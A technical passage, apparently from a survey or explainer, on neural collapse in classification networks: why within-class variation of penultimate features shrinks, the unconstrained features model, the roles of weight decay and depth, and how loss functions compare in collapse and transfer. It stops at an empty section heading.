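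Finally, a single value means little without others for comparison. Measuring an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the value comes from training, and shuffling the labels at random shows what the measure gives when the classes have no structure. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both the final value and the change since initialisation. For a small ResNet trained on FashionMNIST, the final value of its NC1 measure was four times as high with the AdamW optimiser (0.20) as with SGD (0.05), although the percentage falls since initialisation were similar, at 97.2% for AdamW and 99.3% for SGD.

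Zhao and colleagues point out that such measures usually level off at small values above zero, so no cut-off separates collapsed networks from the rest. They propose an additional check, NC0, based on the sum of the final layer's weight vectors over all classes. This sum must approach zero for a network to reach full neural collapse, and it did not do so in training with AdamW. But the proof of this requirement uses only NC2 and NC3, the properties that concern the class means and the final layer, so a network can fail the check while the variation within its classes still shrinks towards zero.

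## Why do classification losses pull the members of a class together?

For all examples with the same label, the loss depends on the encoder's feature vector in the same way. Two photographs labelled "dog" differ in their pixels, but training moves their feature vectors downhill on the same loss surface. For cross-entropy this surface is convex, meaning it curves upwards or stays straight in every direction, so two points sliding down it can get closer together but never further apart. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, can then remove differences that don't help classification.

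This argument is exact if the features can move freely. In a real network, they depend on the input images and on weights that all examples share, and training stops after a limited time. Most of the theory concerns how much of the argument still holds under these conditions.

### The gradient on a feature vector

Let $q_c$ be the softmax probability of class $c$ for an example with features $h$ and correct class $y$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

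$$\nabla_h\,\ell=\sum_{c=1}^{C}q_c\,w_c-w_y,$$

the probability-weighted sum of all class weight vectors minus the weight vector of the correct class. Gradient descent moves the features the opposite way. Since the probabilities sum to one, the step is proportional to

$$w_y-\sum_{c}q_c\,w_c=\sum_{c\neq y}q_c\,(w_y-w_c).$$

If a husky and a poodle are both labelled "dog", each training step moves their features towards the weight vector for "dog" and away from those of the other classes. The steps can differ, because if the classifier gives the poodle a high probability of "cat", the poodle's features move away from "cat" more strongly. But for a given label, the step depends on the image only through its current features.

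The four-point examples used above to compare the measures show how these steps change the spread within a class. Let the weight vectors be $w_A=(\tfrac12,0)$ and $w_B=(-\tfrac12,0)$, without biases. With lengthwise spread, class A has the features (3, 0) and (1, 0), with wrong-class probabilities of 0.05 and 0.27. Both points move right, but the second moves almost six times as fast, so the gap between them narrows. With sideways spread, class A has the features (2, 1) and (2, −1), which both have a wrong-class probability of 0.12. They move right at the same speed, so the distance between them stays the same.

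Convexity extends this to any number of classes. If two members of a class have features $h$ and $h'$ that follow their gradients in very small steps (gradient flow), the distance between them obeys

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert h-h'\rVert^2=-2\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(h)-\nabla\ell(h'),\,h-h'\big\rangle\le 0,$$

because the inner product on the right is never negative for a convex function. The inequality holds even while the classifier's weights change, since both examples face the same weights at every moment.

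Sideways spread can still shrink relative to the distance between classes, because the class means keep moving apart, but only very slowly. In the example with fixed weights, a class mean at horizontal position $x$ moves at speed $1/(1+e^x)$. The squared-distance ratio takes about 49 units of time to fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, and about 22,000 to reach 0.01.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, find a similar slowdown when the features and the classifier's weights train together without a penalty. They prove that when the number of classes is a power of two, gradient flow from a special starting point always ends with the class means and weights in a simplex ETF. But progress slows exponentially as the scores grow, and some starting points lead to arbitrarily long plateaus. The proof covers NC2 and NC3 but not the spread within classes.

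### The unconstrained features model

The unconstrained features model turns this picture into a complete optimisation problem by leaving out the encoder. It treats every feature vector $h_{i,c}$ as a free variable and optimises all of them together with the final layer. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise

$$f(W,H,b)=\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c,i}\ell(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2,$$

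where $W$ contains the class weight vectors, $H$ contains all the features, and the $\lambda$s set the strength of the penalties.

They justify treating the features as free variables by arguing that modern networks are large enough to fit almost any assignment of features to training images. As evidence, they trained large networks on random labels and still observed neural collapse. The penalty on the features has only an indirect counterpart in ordinary training, where weight decay acts on the weights of every layer and small weights keep the features small.

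To show within-class collapse in this model, we start with any $W$, $b$ and features, and replace each feature vector with its class mean $\mu_c$.

The first observation is that the loss cannot rise. Cross-entropy is convex in the features, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at the average of several points is at most the average of their losses:

$$\ell(W\mu_c+b,\,c)\le\frac1n\sum_{i}\ell(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c).$$

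The second is that the feature penalty falls unless the features were already equal, because

$$\sum_i\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2=n\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert h_{i,c}-\mu_c\rVert^2.$$

The replacement therefore lowers $f$ by at least $\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\lVert h_{i,c}-\mu_c\rVert^2$. This amount is positive if the features vary within any class, so every global minimum has $\Sigma_W=0$.

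The proof requires only a positive $\lambda_H$ and a loss that is convex in the scores. It applies to squared error as well as cross-entropy, to classes of unequal size, and to any number of feature dimensions. In practice, though, losses differ in how far they shrink variation.

By the same reasoning, the members of a class have identical features at every critical point of $f$, including any poor solution where training gets stuck. With $W$ and $b$ fixed, each member has the same objective, its share of the loss plus $\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$. This function is strictly convex, so its gradient is zero at only one value of $h$. At a critical point of $f$, the gradient is zero for every member, so they must all have that value.

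Zhu and colleagues also show how the classes are arranged. If all classes have equally many examples and the features have at least as many dimensions as there are classes, then at every global minimum the weight vectors form a simplex ETF and the features of each class are a multiple of its weight vector. If there are more dimensions than classes, every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a strict saddle, where the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. The problem therefore has no bad local minima, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes the saddles.

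One study concludes that neural collapse depends more on the loss and the network's capacity than on the choice of optimiser. In its experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 without augmentation approached neural collapse with all three optimisers tested (SGD, Adam and L-BFGS). Fuzziness was measured on the penultimate features.

### Directions that do not affect the scores

The proof requires the feature penalty. Without it, averaging the features still cannot raise the loss, but it need not lower it either. Xu and Liu prove that the spread within classes can then be arbitrarily large without raising the loss, provided that there are more feature dimensions than classes and at least two examples per class.

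The matrix $W$ has $C$ rows, so if the features have more than $C$ dimensions, some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Wv=0$. Adding $tv$ to the features of one dog and subtracting it from those of another leaves the scores, the loss, the penalties on $W$ and $b$, the class means and $\Sigma_B$ unchanged. But the features of the two dogs can be arbitrarily far apart, because $t$ can be any number.

This freedom is consistent with Xu and Liu's finding that variance outside the span of the class means grew in a ResNet-50. The gradient on the features has no component in directions that leave the scores unchanged, so it cannot directly cause this growth. A likely cause is that all images share the encoder's weights. An update that moves one image's features in a useful direction also moves the features of other images, partly in directions that do not affect the scores.

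The result is consistent with that of Zhu and colleagues, whose objective includes the feature penalty. For real networks, the important question is whether weight decay on the encoder has the same effect as this penalty. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) show in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* that it can if the network ends in at least two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them.

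Their proof uses a property called balancedness. For two consecutive linear layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, it means that

$$W_2^\top W_2\approx W_1W_1^\top.$$

The left side measures how strongly the second layer's output depends on each feature direction, and the right side measures how strongly the first layer's weights feed into it. If the two sides match, a direction that doesn't affect the scores also gets no input from the first layer, so the features can't vary along it. Weight decay produces this match. Under gradient flow, the loss changes both sides equally, so only weight decay changes their difference $D$. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, $\frac{dD}{dt}=-2\lambda D$, so any initial mismatch decays exponentially.

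If a balanced network fits the training labels almost exactly and its weights and features stay bounded, the squared-distance ratio of its penultimate features on the training set must be close to zero. Examples of the same class have almost equal outputs because they are fitted to the same label, and balancedness prevents their penultimate features from varying much in ways that don't affect the outputs.

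Jacot and colleagues also prove that gradient descent reaches this state, under stronger assumptions. They assume a squared-error loss with weight decay, a first layer with at least as many units as there are training examples, and layer widths that never increase after the second layer. The activation function must be smooth with a slope bounded away from zero, which excludes the standard ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), and the initial weights must satisfy a special condition. The theorem does not apply to Xu and Liu's ResNet-50, because a standard ResNet has only one linear layer after its last nonlinearity.

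### What the inputs allow

The unconstrained features model leaves out the inputs, so it predicts the same collapse for photographs as for random noise, provided the encoder can produce the required features. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, examine when a small network can produce those features. They keep the penalty on the features but compute the features from the data with one or two ReLU layers without biases, followed by the linear classifier.

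With one ReLU layer, collapse is often impossible at any width. ReLU features cannot be negative, and at the optimum of the corresponding free model the mean features of different classes are orthogonal, so each unit can be active for only one class. A unit with weights $\beta$ that is active for dogs must satisfy

$$\langle\beta,x\rangle=a\ \text{ for every dog},\qquad \langle\beta,x\rangle\le 0\ \text{ for everything else},$$

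with the same positive number $a$ for all dogs. Such a $\beta$ separates the dogs from all other classes by a flat boundary in pixel space. If the raw data don't allow this, the network cannot collapse, and more units don't help because each faces the same conditions.

Even separable data can fail to collapse exactly. The equalities for $n$ examples form $n$ equations, with one unknown per input dimension. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and each class has about 6,000 training images, so in general no exact solution exists. A solution always exists if the training examples from all classes together are linearly independent, which requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. For cases between these two, Hong and Ling analyse classes that are Gaussian clusters and find that collapse is more likely when the noise is smaller relative to the cluster means.

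A second ReLU layer removes the obstacle if the first is wide enough. A wide layer with random weights maps the training examples to linearly independent vectors, from which the next layer can produce collapsed features. The proof assumes that the inputs have length one, that no two are parallel, and that the first layer's width is of order $N\log N$ times a factor that depends on the data, where $N$ is the number of training examples. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, $N\log N$ alone is about 660,000 units. Practical networks are far narrower, but they may still be able to produce collapsed features, because the proof doesn't show that this width is necessary. The results also cover only the best possible weights and don't show whether training finds them.

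Hong and Ling's analysis shows why measuring collapse only on training data can mislead. With two Gaussian clusters and sufficiently many input dimensions, features collapse at the optimum no matter how noisy the clusters are. But when the noise is large, any classifier with two ReLU units that collapses the training set still misclassifies many new examples.

Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2023), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, represent the limits of the encoder more simply. They add a term to the unconstrained features model, with squared-error loss, that keeps the features near given starting features $h^0_{i,c}$:

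$$\frac{\beta}{2Cn}\sum_{c,i}\lVert h_{i,c}-h^0_{i,c}\rVert^2.$$

The starting features stand for the output of an earlier layer, and a large $\beta$ means that the layers in between can change them only slightly. If the starting features have some within-class variation and $\beta$ is large enough, the optimised features have a lower squared-distance ratio than the starting features, but not a ratio of zero. Each layer thus removes part of the variation, which fits networks that collapse gradually and incompletely. Tirer and colleagues tested this by training a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, with the earlier layers fixed. Fuzziness and the squared-distance ratio fell as they added layers.

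The model also predicts which weight decay matters most. When the starting features are already nearly collapsed, a small deviation within a class keeps at least the fraction

$$1-\frac1\beta\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_H}{\lambda_W}}$$

of its size. A stronger penalty on the features lowers this bound and so allows more shrinkage, while a stronger penalty on the final layer raises it. Tirer and colleagues compared ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in which they doubled or removed the weight decay either in the convolutional layers or in the final layer. For both squared error and cross-entropy, changing it in the convolutional layers altered the fuzziness of the penultimate features more. More weight decay there brought the features closer to collapse, and none left them further away.

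### How a layer can remove variation

Neither model describes what the weights of a layer do to the variation. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose a mechanism based on how sensitive the network's output is to each direction in a layer's input. For a predictor $f$ with $C$ outputs and $N$ training inputs $x_i$, the average gradient outer product is the matrix

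$$M=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\nabla f_c(x_i)\,\nabla f_c(x_i)^\top.$$

The matrix $M$ is large in directions where a small change to the input changes the output a lot, and zero in directions where such a change has no effect. Multiplying the features by $M$ therefore shrinks variation that is irrelevant to the labels.

In the simplest case this produces full collapse in one step. Suppose a linear predictor $f(x)=Bx$ fits the labels exactly, so that $Bx$ equals the target vector $e_y$ for every training example of class $y$. Its gradients are the rows of $B$, so $M=B^\top B$ and

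$$Mx=B^\top Bx=B^\top e_y.$$

The result depends only on the label, so all dogs end up at the same point.

Beaglehole and colleagues study this effect in the deep recursive feature machine, which builds a network without backpropagation. At each layer, it fits a kernel regression to the labels, multiplies the features by the square root of that predictor's $M$, and applies a random nonlinear map. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the training features were nearly collapsed after 18 layers. All of the improvement in the squared-distance ratio came from the multiplication, and the random maps made the ratio worse. They prove that the features approach collapse exponentially with depth, up to a small error, if the examples are linearly independent (which requires at least as many dimensions as examples) and the regression kernel is close enough to linear.

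The evidence for ordinary networks is less direct. Earlier work found that $W^\top W$, computed from a layer's weights, tends to resemble $M$ for that layer. Beaglehole and colleagues trained networks with SGD from small initial weights and found an average correlation of 0.74 between the two matrices, both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on MNIST. They then split each of five fully connected layers into two parts: the part of the weight matrix that determines $W^\top W$, and the remaining rotation followed by the ReLU. The first part caused most of the fall in the squared-distance ratio.

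This shows that the linear part of a layer produces most of the collapse, but the evidence linking $M$ to the collapse is only a correlation. The nonlinearity is still necessary, because a purely linear network could not fit the labels. The correlation is most reliable for small initial weights, so the mechanism may matter less in networks that start with large ones.

### Why depth brings the simplified model closer

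*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that very deep networks can behave as if their features could be chosen freely. The networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input, and apply LayerNorm, which gives every feature vector a mean of zero and the same length. As the number of blocks $L$ grows, the penultimate features and final weights of the best possible network approach an optimum of an unconstrained features model, and their distance from it shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt L$. For cross-entropy and squared error with balanced classes, every such optimum is fully collapsed.

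The reason is that many small corrections cost less than one large one. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by $e^a$. If each of $L$ blocks multiplies it by $1+a/L$, the product approaches $e^a$, and the sum of the squared weights is

$$L\cdot\left(\frac aL\right)^2=\frac{a^2}{L}.$$

The weight-decay penalty for moving features to where the loss is lowest approaches zero as the network gets deeper. The model needs no separate penalty on the features because LayerNorm fixes their length. If part of that length lies in a direction that doesn't affect the class scores, less is left for separating the classes, so variation in such directions now raises the loss.

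The theorem requires identical training inputs to have the same label. This condition is realistic for image or text classification but not for language model pretraining, where the same context can have many continuations. When the condition fails, the optimum generally isn't collapsed.

The result also depends on the number of linear layers in each block. With one, it holds for constant weight decay. With two, the correction $a/L$ is the product of two weights of size $\sqrt{a/L}$, and the sum of squared weights over all blocks no longer falls with depth. The theorem then holds only if the weight decay outside the final layer falls towards zero faster than $1/\log L$ as the network gets deeper. With constant weight decay, Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which collapse fails. This open case is the closest to practice, since the blocks of standard ResNets contain two or three convolutional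 layers, the feed-forward blocks of transformers contain two linear layers, and people rarely reduce weight decay for deeper networks.

The theorem also describes the best possible network, which training may not find. To test whether trained networks follow the same trend, Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or IMDB film reviews. The squared-distance ratio of the penultimate features was lower in deeper networks. These networks had a width of only 64, and most had one linear layer per block. For the ResNets with two such layers per block, the weight decay fell in proportion to $1/L$.

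### How long collapse takes

For free features, the penalty sets the speed of collapse. Adding $\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$ to each example's objective strengthens the earlier inequality for two members of a class to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert h-h'\rVert^2\le-2\lambda_H\lVert h-h'\rVert^2.$$

The squared distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_Ht}$ in every direction, including those that don't affect the scores. For squared error, Tirer and colleagues prove the same rate for the trace of $\Sigma_W$ when the final layer is always optimal for the current features. Fitting the labels doesn't depend on the penalty in this way, so a network can reach perfect training accuracy long before its classes collapse.

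Sakamoto and Sato establish the two time scales for complete networks. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the training loss becomes small within on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, and the rescaled within-class variance of the penultimate features becomes small within on the order of $1/(\lambda\eta)$ steps. With a common weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, the second step count is 2,000 times the first, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem shows only that these times are sufficient, so a long delay is possible but not proven to occur. The theorem builds on the result of Jacot and colleagues and needs the same assumptions about the loss, the widths, the activation function and the initial weights.

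Sakamoto and Sato observed this delay in a four-layer network trained on MNIST. They made the initial weights eight times the usual size, which is known to produce grokking, where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has levelled off. The within-class variance of the training features fell when test accuracy rose, rather than when the network first fitted the training set. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

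The dependence on weight decay also explains an apparent conflict. Garrod and colleagues prove that training without any penalty eventually produces the geometry of neural collapse, whereas Zhao and colleagues conclude from almost 3,900 training runs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 that weight decay is necessary. The proof applies to unlimited training time, while the runs lasted 200 epochs. The training loss is a poor measure of how far collapse has progressed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, two runs that differed only in momentum (the share of previous steps that carries over into the next) ended with almost the same loss but clearly different degrees of neural collapse.

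How an optimiser applies weight decay also matters. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling it (coupled decay), whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step (decoupled decay). In the FashionMNIST runs described earlier, Adam ended with an NC1 value of 0.04, about as low as SGD with coupled decay. AdamW ended much higher, and decoupled decay raised the value for SGD to 0.26. Zhu and colleagues found that the optimiser hardly matters, but their tests did not include AdamW.

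For SGD, at least part of the gap may come from the strength of the decay rather than from whether it is coupled or decoupled. Momentum accumulates coupled decay over many steps, so at the common momentum of 0.9 it is about ten times as strong as decoupled decay with the same setting.

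## Which loss functions shrink within-class variation most?

The loss function, like the optimiser and weight decay, strongly affects how much classes collapse. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine training objectives on ImageNet and found that squared error collapsed the classes most and plain softmax cross-entropy least. Objectives that collapsed the classes more usually produced features less useful for new tasks. Two other results seem to contradict these findings. One is a proof that common losses all lead to the same collapsed solution. The other is that a new loss collapses classes more than cross-entropy but transfers better.

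### Nine objectives on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50s with each objective, using ordinary random crops and flips. They tuned the settings of each objective on held-out images and stopped at the epoch with the best held-out accuracy, which was between epochs 146 and 196. The baseline was softmax cross-entropy, and the alternatives were:

- label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all classes equally
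- sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question
- dropout, which sets a random selection of the penultimate features to zero at each training step
- logit normalisation, which fixes the length of the vector of class scores (logits)
- extra weight decay on the final layer
- a logit penalty, which adds the squared length of the score vector to the loss
- cosine softmax, which computes the scores from the cosines between the features and the class weight vectors, divided by a temperature
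- squared error between the scores and fixed target values

They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to the penultimate features on eight downstream datasets: Food-101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Birdsnap, SUN397, Stanford Cars, Oxford-IIIT Pets and Oxford Flowers. The table gives the results for Cars and Pets. They computed class separation $R^2$ from the penultimate features of ImageNet training images, and higher values mean more collapse.

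| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Cars, probe | Cars, fine-tuned | Pets, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
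| Extra weight decay | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% | 84.7% |

Every alternative collapsed the classes more than softmax cross-entropy did, and all except squared error significantly improved ImageNet accuracy. Greater collapse generally came with worse transfer. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and mean probe accuracy on the eight datasets was −0.93. Logit normalisation was an exception on Cars, where it did worse than extra weight decay and the logit penalty despite collapsing the classes less. Inception v3, which has no residual connections, showed a similar pattern. Its probe accuracy on Cars was 64.4% with softmax cross-entropy, 38.0% with cosine softmax and 18.8% with squared error.

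The ranking depends only slightly on the measure. Fuzziness divided by the number of classes was 21.2 for softmax cross-entropy, 9.0 for label smoothing, 7.0 for sigmoid cross-entropy, 6.1 for extra weight decay and 2.7 for the logit penalty, the same order as for $R^2$. Of these objectives, only dropout (9.7) changes rank, moving next to softmax cross-entropy. A closer fit to the training images does not explain the extra collapse, since training accuracy was 93.6% with softmax cross-entropy and 91.7% with squared error.

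The nine objectives differ in many ways at once, so a second experiment that varied only the temperature of cosine softmax is stronger evidence. As the temperature rose from 0.01 to 0.08, $R^2$ rose from 0.236 to 0.770 and probe accuracy on Cars fell from 62.9% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6%, but it had already reached this level at a temperature of 0.04. Accuracy on Cars fell by 19 percentage points between 0.04 and 0.08.

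More accurate networks don't have to be more collapsed. AutoAugment, a stronger form of data augmentation, raised the ImageNet accuracy of networks trained with softmax cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7%, about as much as the alternative losses did, but barely changed $R^2$ (0.349 to 0.353).

### Which tasks suffer

Pets is the exception among the downstream datasets. Most of the alternatives slightly improved probe accuracy there, and only cosine softmax and squared error reduced it. Kornblith and colleagues attribute this to class overlap, because 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Pets are also ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet network's predictions into Pets breeds, without training a probe, gives 71.2% accuracy. The same procedure gives 4.0% on Cars, which shares no classes with ImageNet.

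They tested the explanation by discarding the final layer and fitting a new ImageNet classifier to the frozen features of 40,000 validation images. On 10,000 other images, the features from softmax cross-entropy now did worst, and those with greater class separation did much better. Collapsed features work well on new images from the classes they were trained on but are worse for other classes, including classes very unlike those in ImageNet. On a large held-out set of chest X-rays, for example, softmax cross-entropy gave the best features for detecting four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

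Fine-tuning removes almost all of these differences. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 86.2% for softmax cross-entropy and at most 86.4% for any other objective. Cosine softmax had the lowest average, 85.1%, largely because of SUN397, a dataset of scenes. On Cars, the accuracy of the network trained with squared error rose from 15.3% with a probe to 91.4% with fine-tuning.

The choice of loss probably affects mainly the last layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared layers by centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks find the same pairs of images similar. Networks trained with different losses were alike up to about the thirteenth of the ResNet-50's sixteen blocks and diverged after that. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of the features were nonzero with softmax cross-entropy, compared with less than 25% for logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.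 Fine-tuning changes the late layers most, so it can rebuild what the loss removed there.

### How each loss acts on the spread

With cross-entropy, the gradient on an example's features becomes small once the example is well classified, so the remaining within-class variation shrinks very slowly. With many other losses, the gradient takes longer to fade.

**Label smoothing** does this by giving the scores a finite target. With smoothing strength $\alpha$ and $C$ classes, the target probability is $1-\alpha+\alpha/C$ for the correct class and $\alpha/C$ for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct score exceeds every other score by exactly

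$$\log\left(1+\frac{C(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\right),$$

which is about 9.1 for 1,000 classes and $\alpha=0.1$. An example that falls short moves up, and one that overshoots moves back.

In the lengthwise example from earlier, class A has the features (3, 0) and (1, 0), and the two class weight vectors are $(\pm\tfrac12,0)$. With plain cross-entropy, both points keep moving right, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.18 after 100 units of time. With label smoothing of 0.1, both points approach (2.94, 0), and the gap shrinks to less than 0.01 in the same time.

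Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* that label smoothing also pushes all the wrong classes towards equal scores. A photograph of a husky should then score no higher for "wolf" than for "lorry", so the scores no longer show that the dog looks like a wolf. Cross-entropy exerts the same pressure in principle, because for a given average of the wrong scores it is lowest when they are equal. But this pressure disappears as the wrong-class probabilities approach zero, whereas label smoothing keeps them at $\alpha/C$.

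**Squared error** also sets a target for each score, which in the version Kornblith and colleagues used is 60 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The gradient on a score is proportional to its distance from the target, whether or not the network already classifies the example correctly. This is consistent with squared error ranking first.

With fixed class weights, none of these losses acts on sideways spread, because it doesn't change the scores. **Feature normalisation**, as in cosine softmax, makes the scores depend on it. In the sideways example, class A has the features (2, 1) and (2, −1). Scaled to length one, they become about (0.89, 0.45) and (0.89, −0.45), and their cosine with the class direction (1, 0) is 0.89. The cosine reaches 1 only when the sideways part is zero. Normalisation also removes differences in length, so the features (3, 0) and (1, 0) of the lengthwise example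 become identical.

The **temperature** $\tau$ determines how close to the class direction an example has to be. Take 1,000 classes, no biases, and an example with the same cosine to every wrong class. To bring the total probability of the wrong classes down to 1%, its cosine with the correct class must be higher by

$$\tau\ln(999\cdot 99)\approx 11.5\,\tau.$$

At a temperature of 0.01, this advantage is only 0.115, so an example at right angles to all the wrong classes can lie up to 83 degrees from its own class direction. That leaves room for a lot of variation within the class. At 0.08, the advantage is 0.92, and the example must lie within 23 degrees. This explains why $R^2$ rose with the temperature in the experiment above.

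Extra weight decay on the final layer and the logit penalty probably work in a similar way. Both discourage large scores, so the network has to separate the classes through more consistent features. In Tirer and colleagues' model, a stronger penalty on the final layer instead preserves variation within classes. This does not necessarily contradict the weight decay result, because their bound concerns squared error and nearly collapsed features, and the ImageNet networks were far from collapse.

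**Center loss** targets the spread directly. It adds to cross-entropy a penalty on the squared distance between each example's features and a centre for its class:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\lVert h_i-c_{y_i}\rVert^2.$$

Here $c_{y_i}$ is a running estimate of the class mean. The penalty acts equally on sideways and lengthwise spread. Mapping all images to one point would minimize it, so it must be combined with cross-entropy. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features and enlarging the final layer's weights, without changing within-class variation relative to the distance between classes.

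**Angular-margin losses** such as ArcFace, CosFace and SphereFace come from face recognition, where each person is a class and the variation within a class is mostly pose, lighting and expression. They start from cosine softmax and make the training task harder. If $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the correct class direction, ArcFace replaces $\cos\theta$ with $\cos(\theta+m)$, so the loss treats an example as further from its class than it is. At a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) reduces the permitted angle in the calculation above from 83 to about 55 degrees. CosFace subtracts the margin from the cosine instead, and SphereFace multiplies the angle.

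Kornblith and colleagues did not test explicit margins, but they cite two studies that reached opposite conclusions about class separation in few-shot learning, where a classifier has only a few examples of each new class. Goldblum, Reich and colleagues improved accuracy with a regulariser that increases class separation, while Liu, Cao and colleagues improved it with a negative margin, which reduces class separation.

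### Do all losses end at the same solution?

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, argue that the choice of loss hardly matters if the network is large enough and trained for long enough. Their theorem extends the results on the unconstrained features model to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies an example's cross-entropy by $(1-q_y)^\gamma$, where $q_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, to give less weight to examples with a high $q_y$.

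The proof uses a lower bound that each of these losses has. The bound depends only on how far the correct score exceeds the average wrong score, and the loss reaches it only when all the wrong scores are equal. If the classes are balanced, features and weights are penalized, and there are more feature dimensions than classes, then at every global minimum the features of each class collapse to a single point and the class means form a simplex ETF. Earlier work had shown the same for squared error. On the training data, the optimal features for all four losses therefore differ only in rotation and scale.

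Zhou and colleagues compared four loss functions using wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. After 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, the widest network reached 100% training accuracy with every loss. The fuzziness of its penultimate features on the training set was small for all four losses, and the test accuracies were nearly the same. In some narrower or more briefly trained networks, test accuracy differed clearly between losses. They therefore attribute the reported advantages of particular losses to training that stopped before reaching the collapsed solution.

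This is consistent with the ImageNet comparison, because those networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. They stopped at a training accuracy of 92 to 94%, and a fuzziness of 21 for softmax cross-entropy is very far from collapse. The theory of Zhou and colleagues allows the losses to differ in that state. Zhou and colleagues compared accuracy only on the source classes and left transfer to future work.

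It is less clear that longer training would have made the ImageNet networks alike. Kornblith and colleagues found that training-set $R^2$ peaked at epoch 32 for softmax cross-entropy and then fell, while for all other objectives it was highest at the end, so softmax was diverging from the other losses. Xu and Liu's ResNet-50 on ImageNet instead became more collapsed during training, so the decline under softmax may depend on the training recipe.

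Differences between losses can also persist after long training. Guo and colleagues trained ResNets for 800 epochs without augmentation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, using either cross-entropy or label smoothing of strength 0.05. With label smoothing, the fuzziness of the penultimate features fell faster and ended lower than with cross-entropy. Changing the smoothing strength between 0.02 and 0.8 made little difference, but very weak and very strong smoothing both led to less collapse.

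Guo and colleagues also solve the unconstrained features model exactly for both losses. With smoothing strength $\alpha$, $N$ training examples and penalties $\lambda_W$ and $\lambda_H$ on weights and features, the correct score at the optimum exceeds every other by

$$\log\left(\frac{C}{s}-C+1\right),\qquad s=\alpha+\sqrt{CN\lambda_W\lambda_H},$$

as long as $s$ is less than 1. Smoothing and the penalties enter only through their sum, so more smoothing makes the optimal features and weights smaller but leaves their fully collapsed arrangement the same.

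The losses differ in how fast training reaches collapse. Guo and colleagues prove that label smoothing gives the loss surface around the optimum a lower condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature), which usually speeds up gradient descent. The proof holds either the weights or the features fixed while the other varies, so it only partly explains training in which both change together.

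As an exception to the shared solution, *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) reports that with normalised features, the best solutions under label smoothing are not collapsed if the temperature, which divides the cosines, is low enough. A likely reason is that full alignment would overshoot the target. With 1,000 classes and smoothing of 0.1, the correct class's score should lead the others by 9.1. At a temperature of 0.05, fully aligned features would give a lead of about 20, so the best features keep some distance from their class direction.

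The theorem describes the solution that several losses would reach under ideal conditions, while the ImageNet comparison describes networks as people usually train them. The comparison is the better guide for someone who wants to reuse such a network's frozen features. The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that even near the collapsed solution, two losses could leave usefully different amounts of within-class variation.

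### Losses designed to collapse classes

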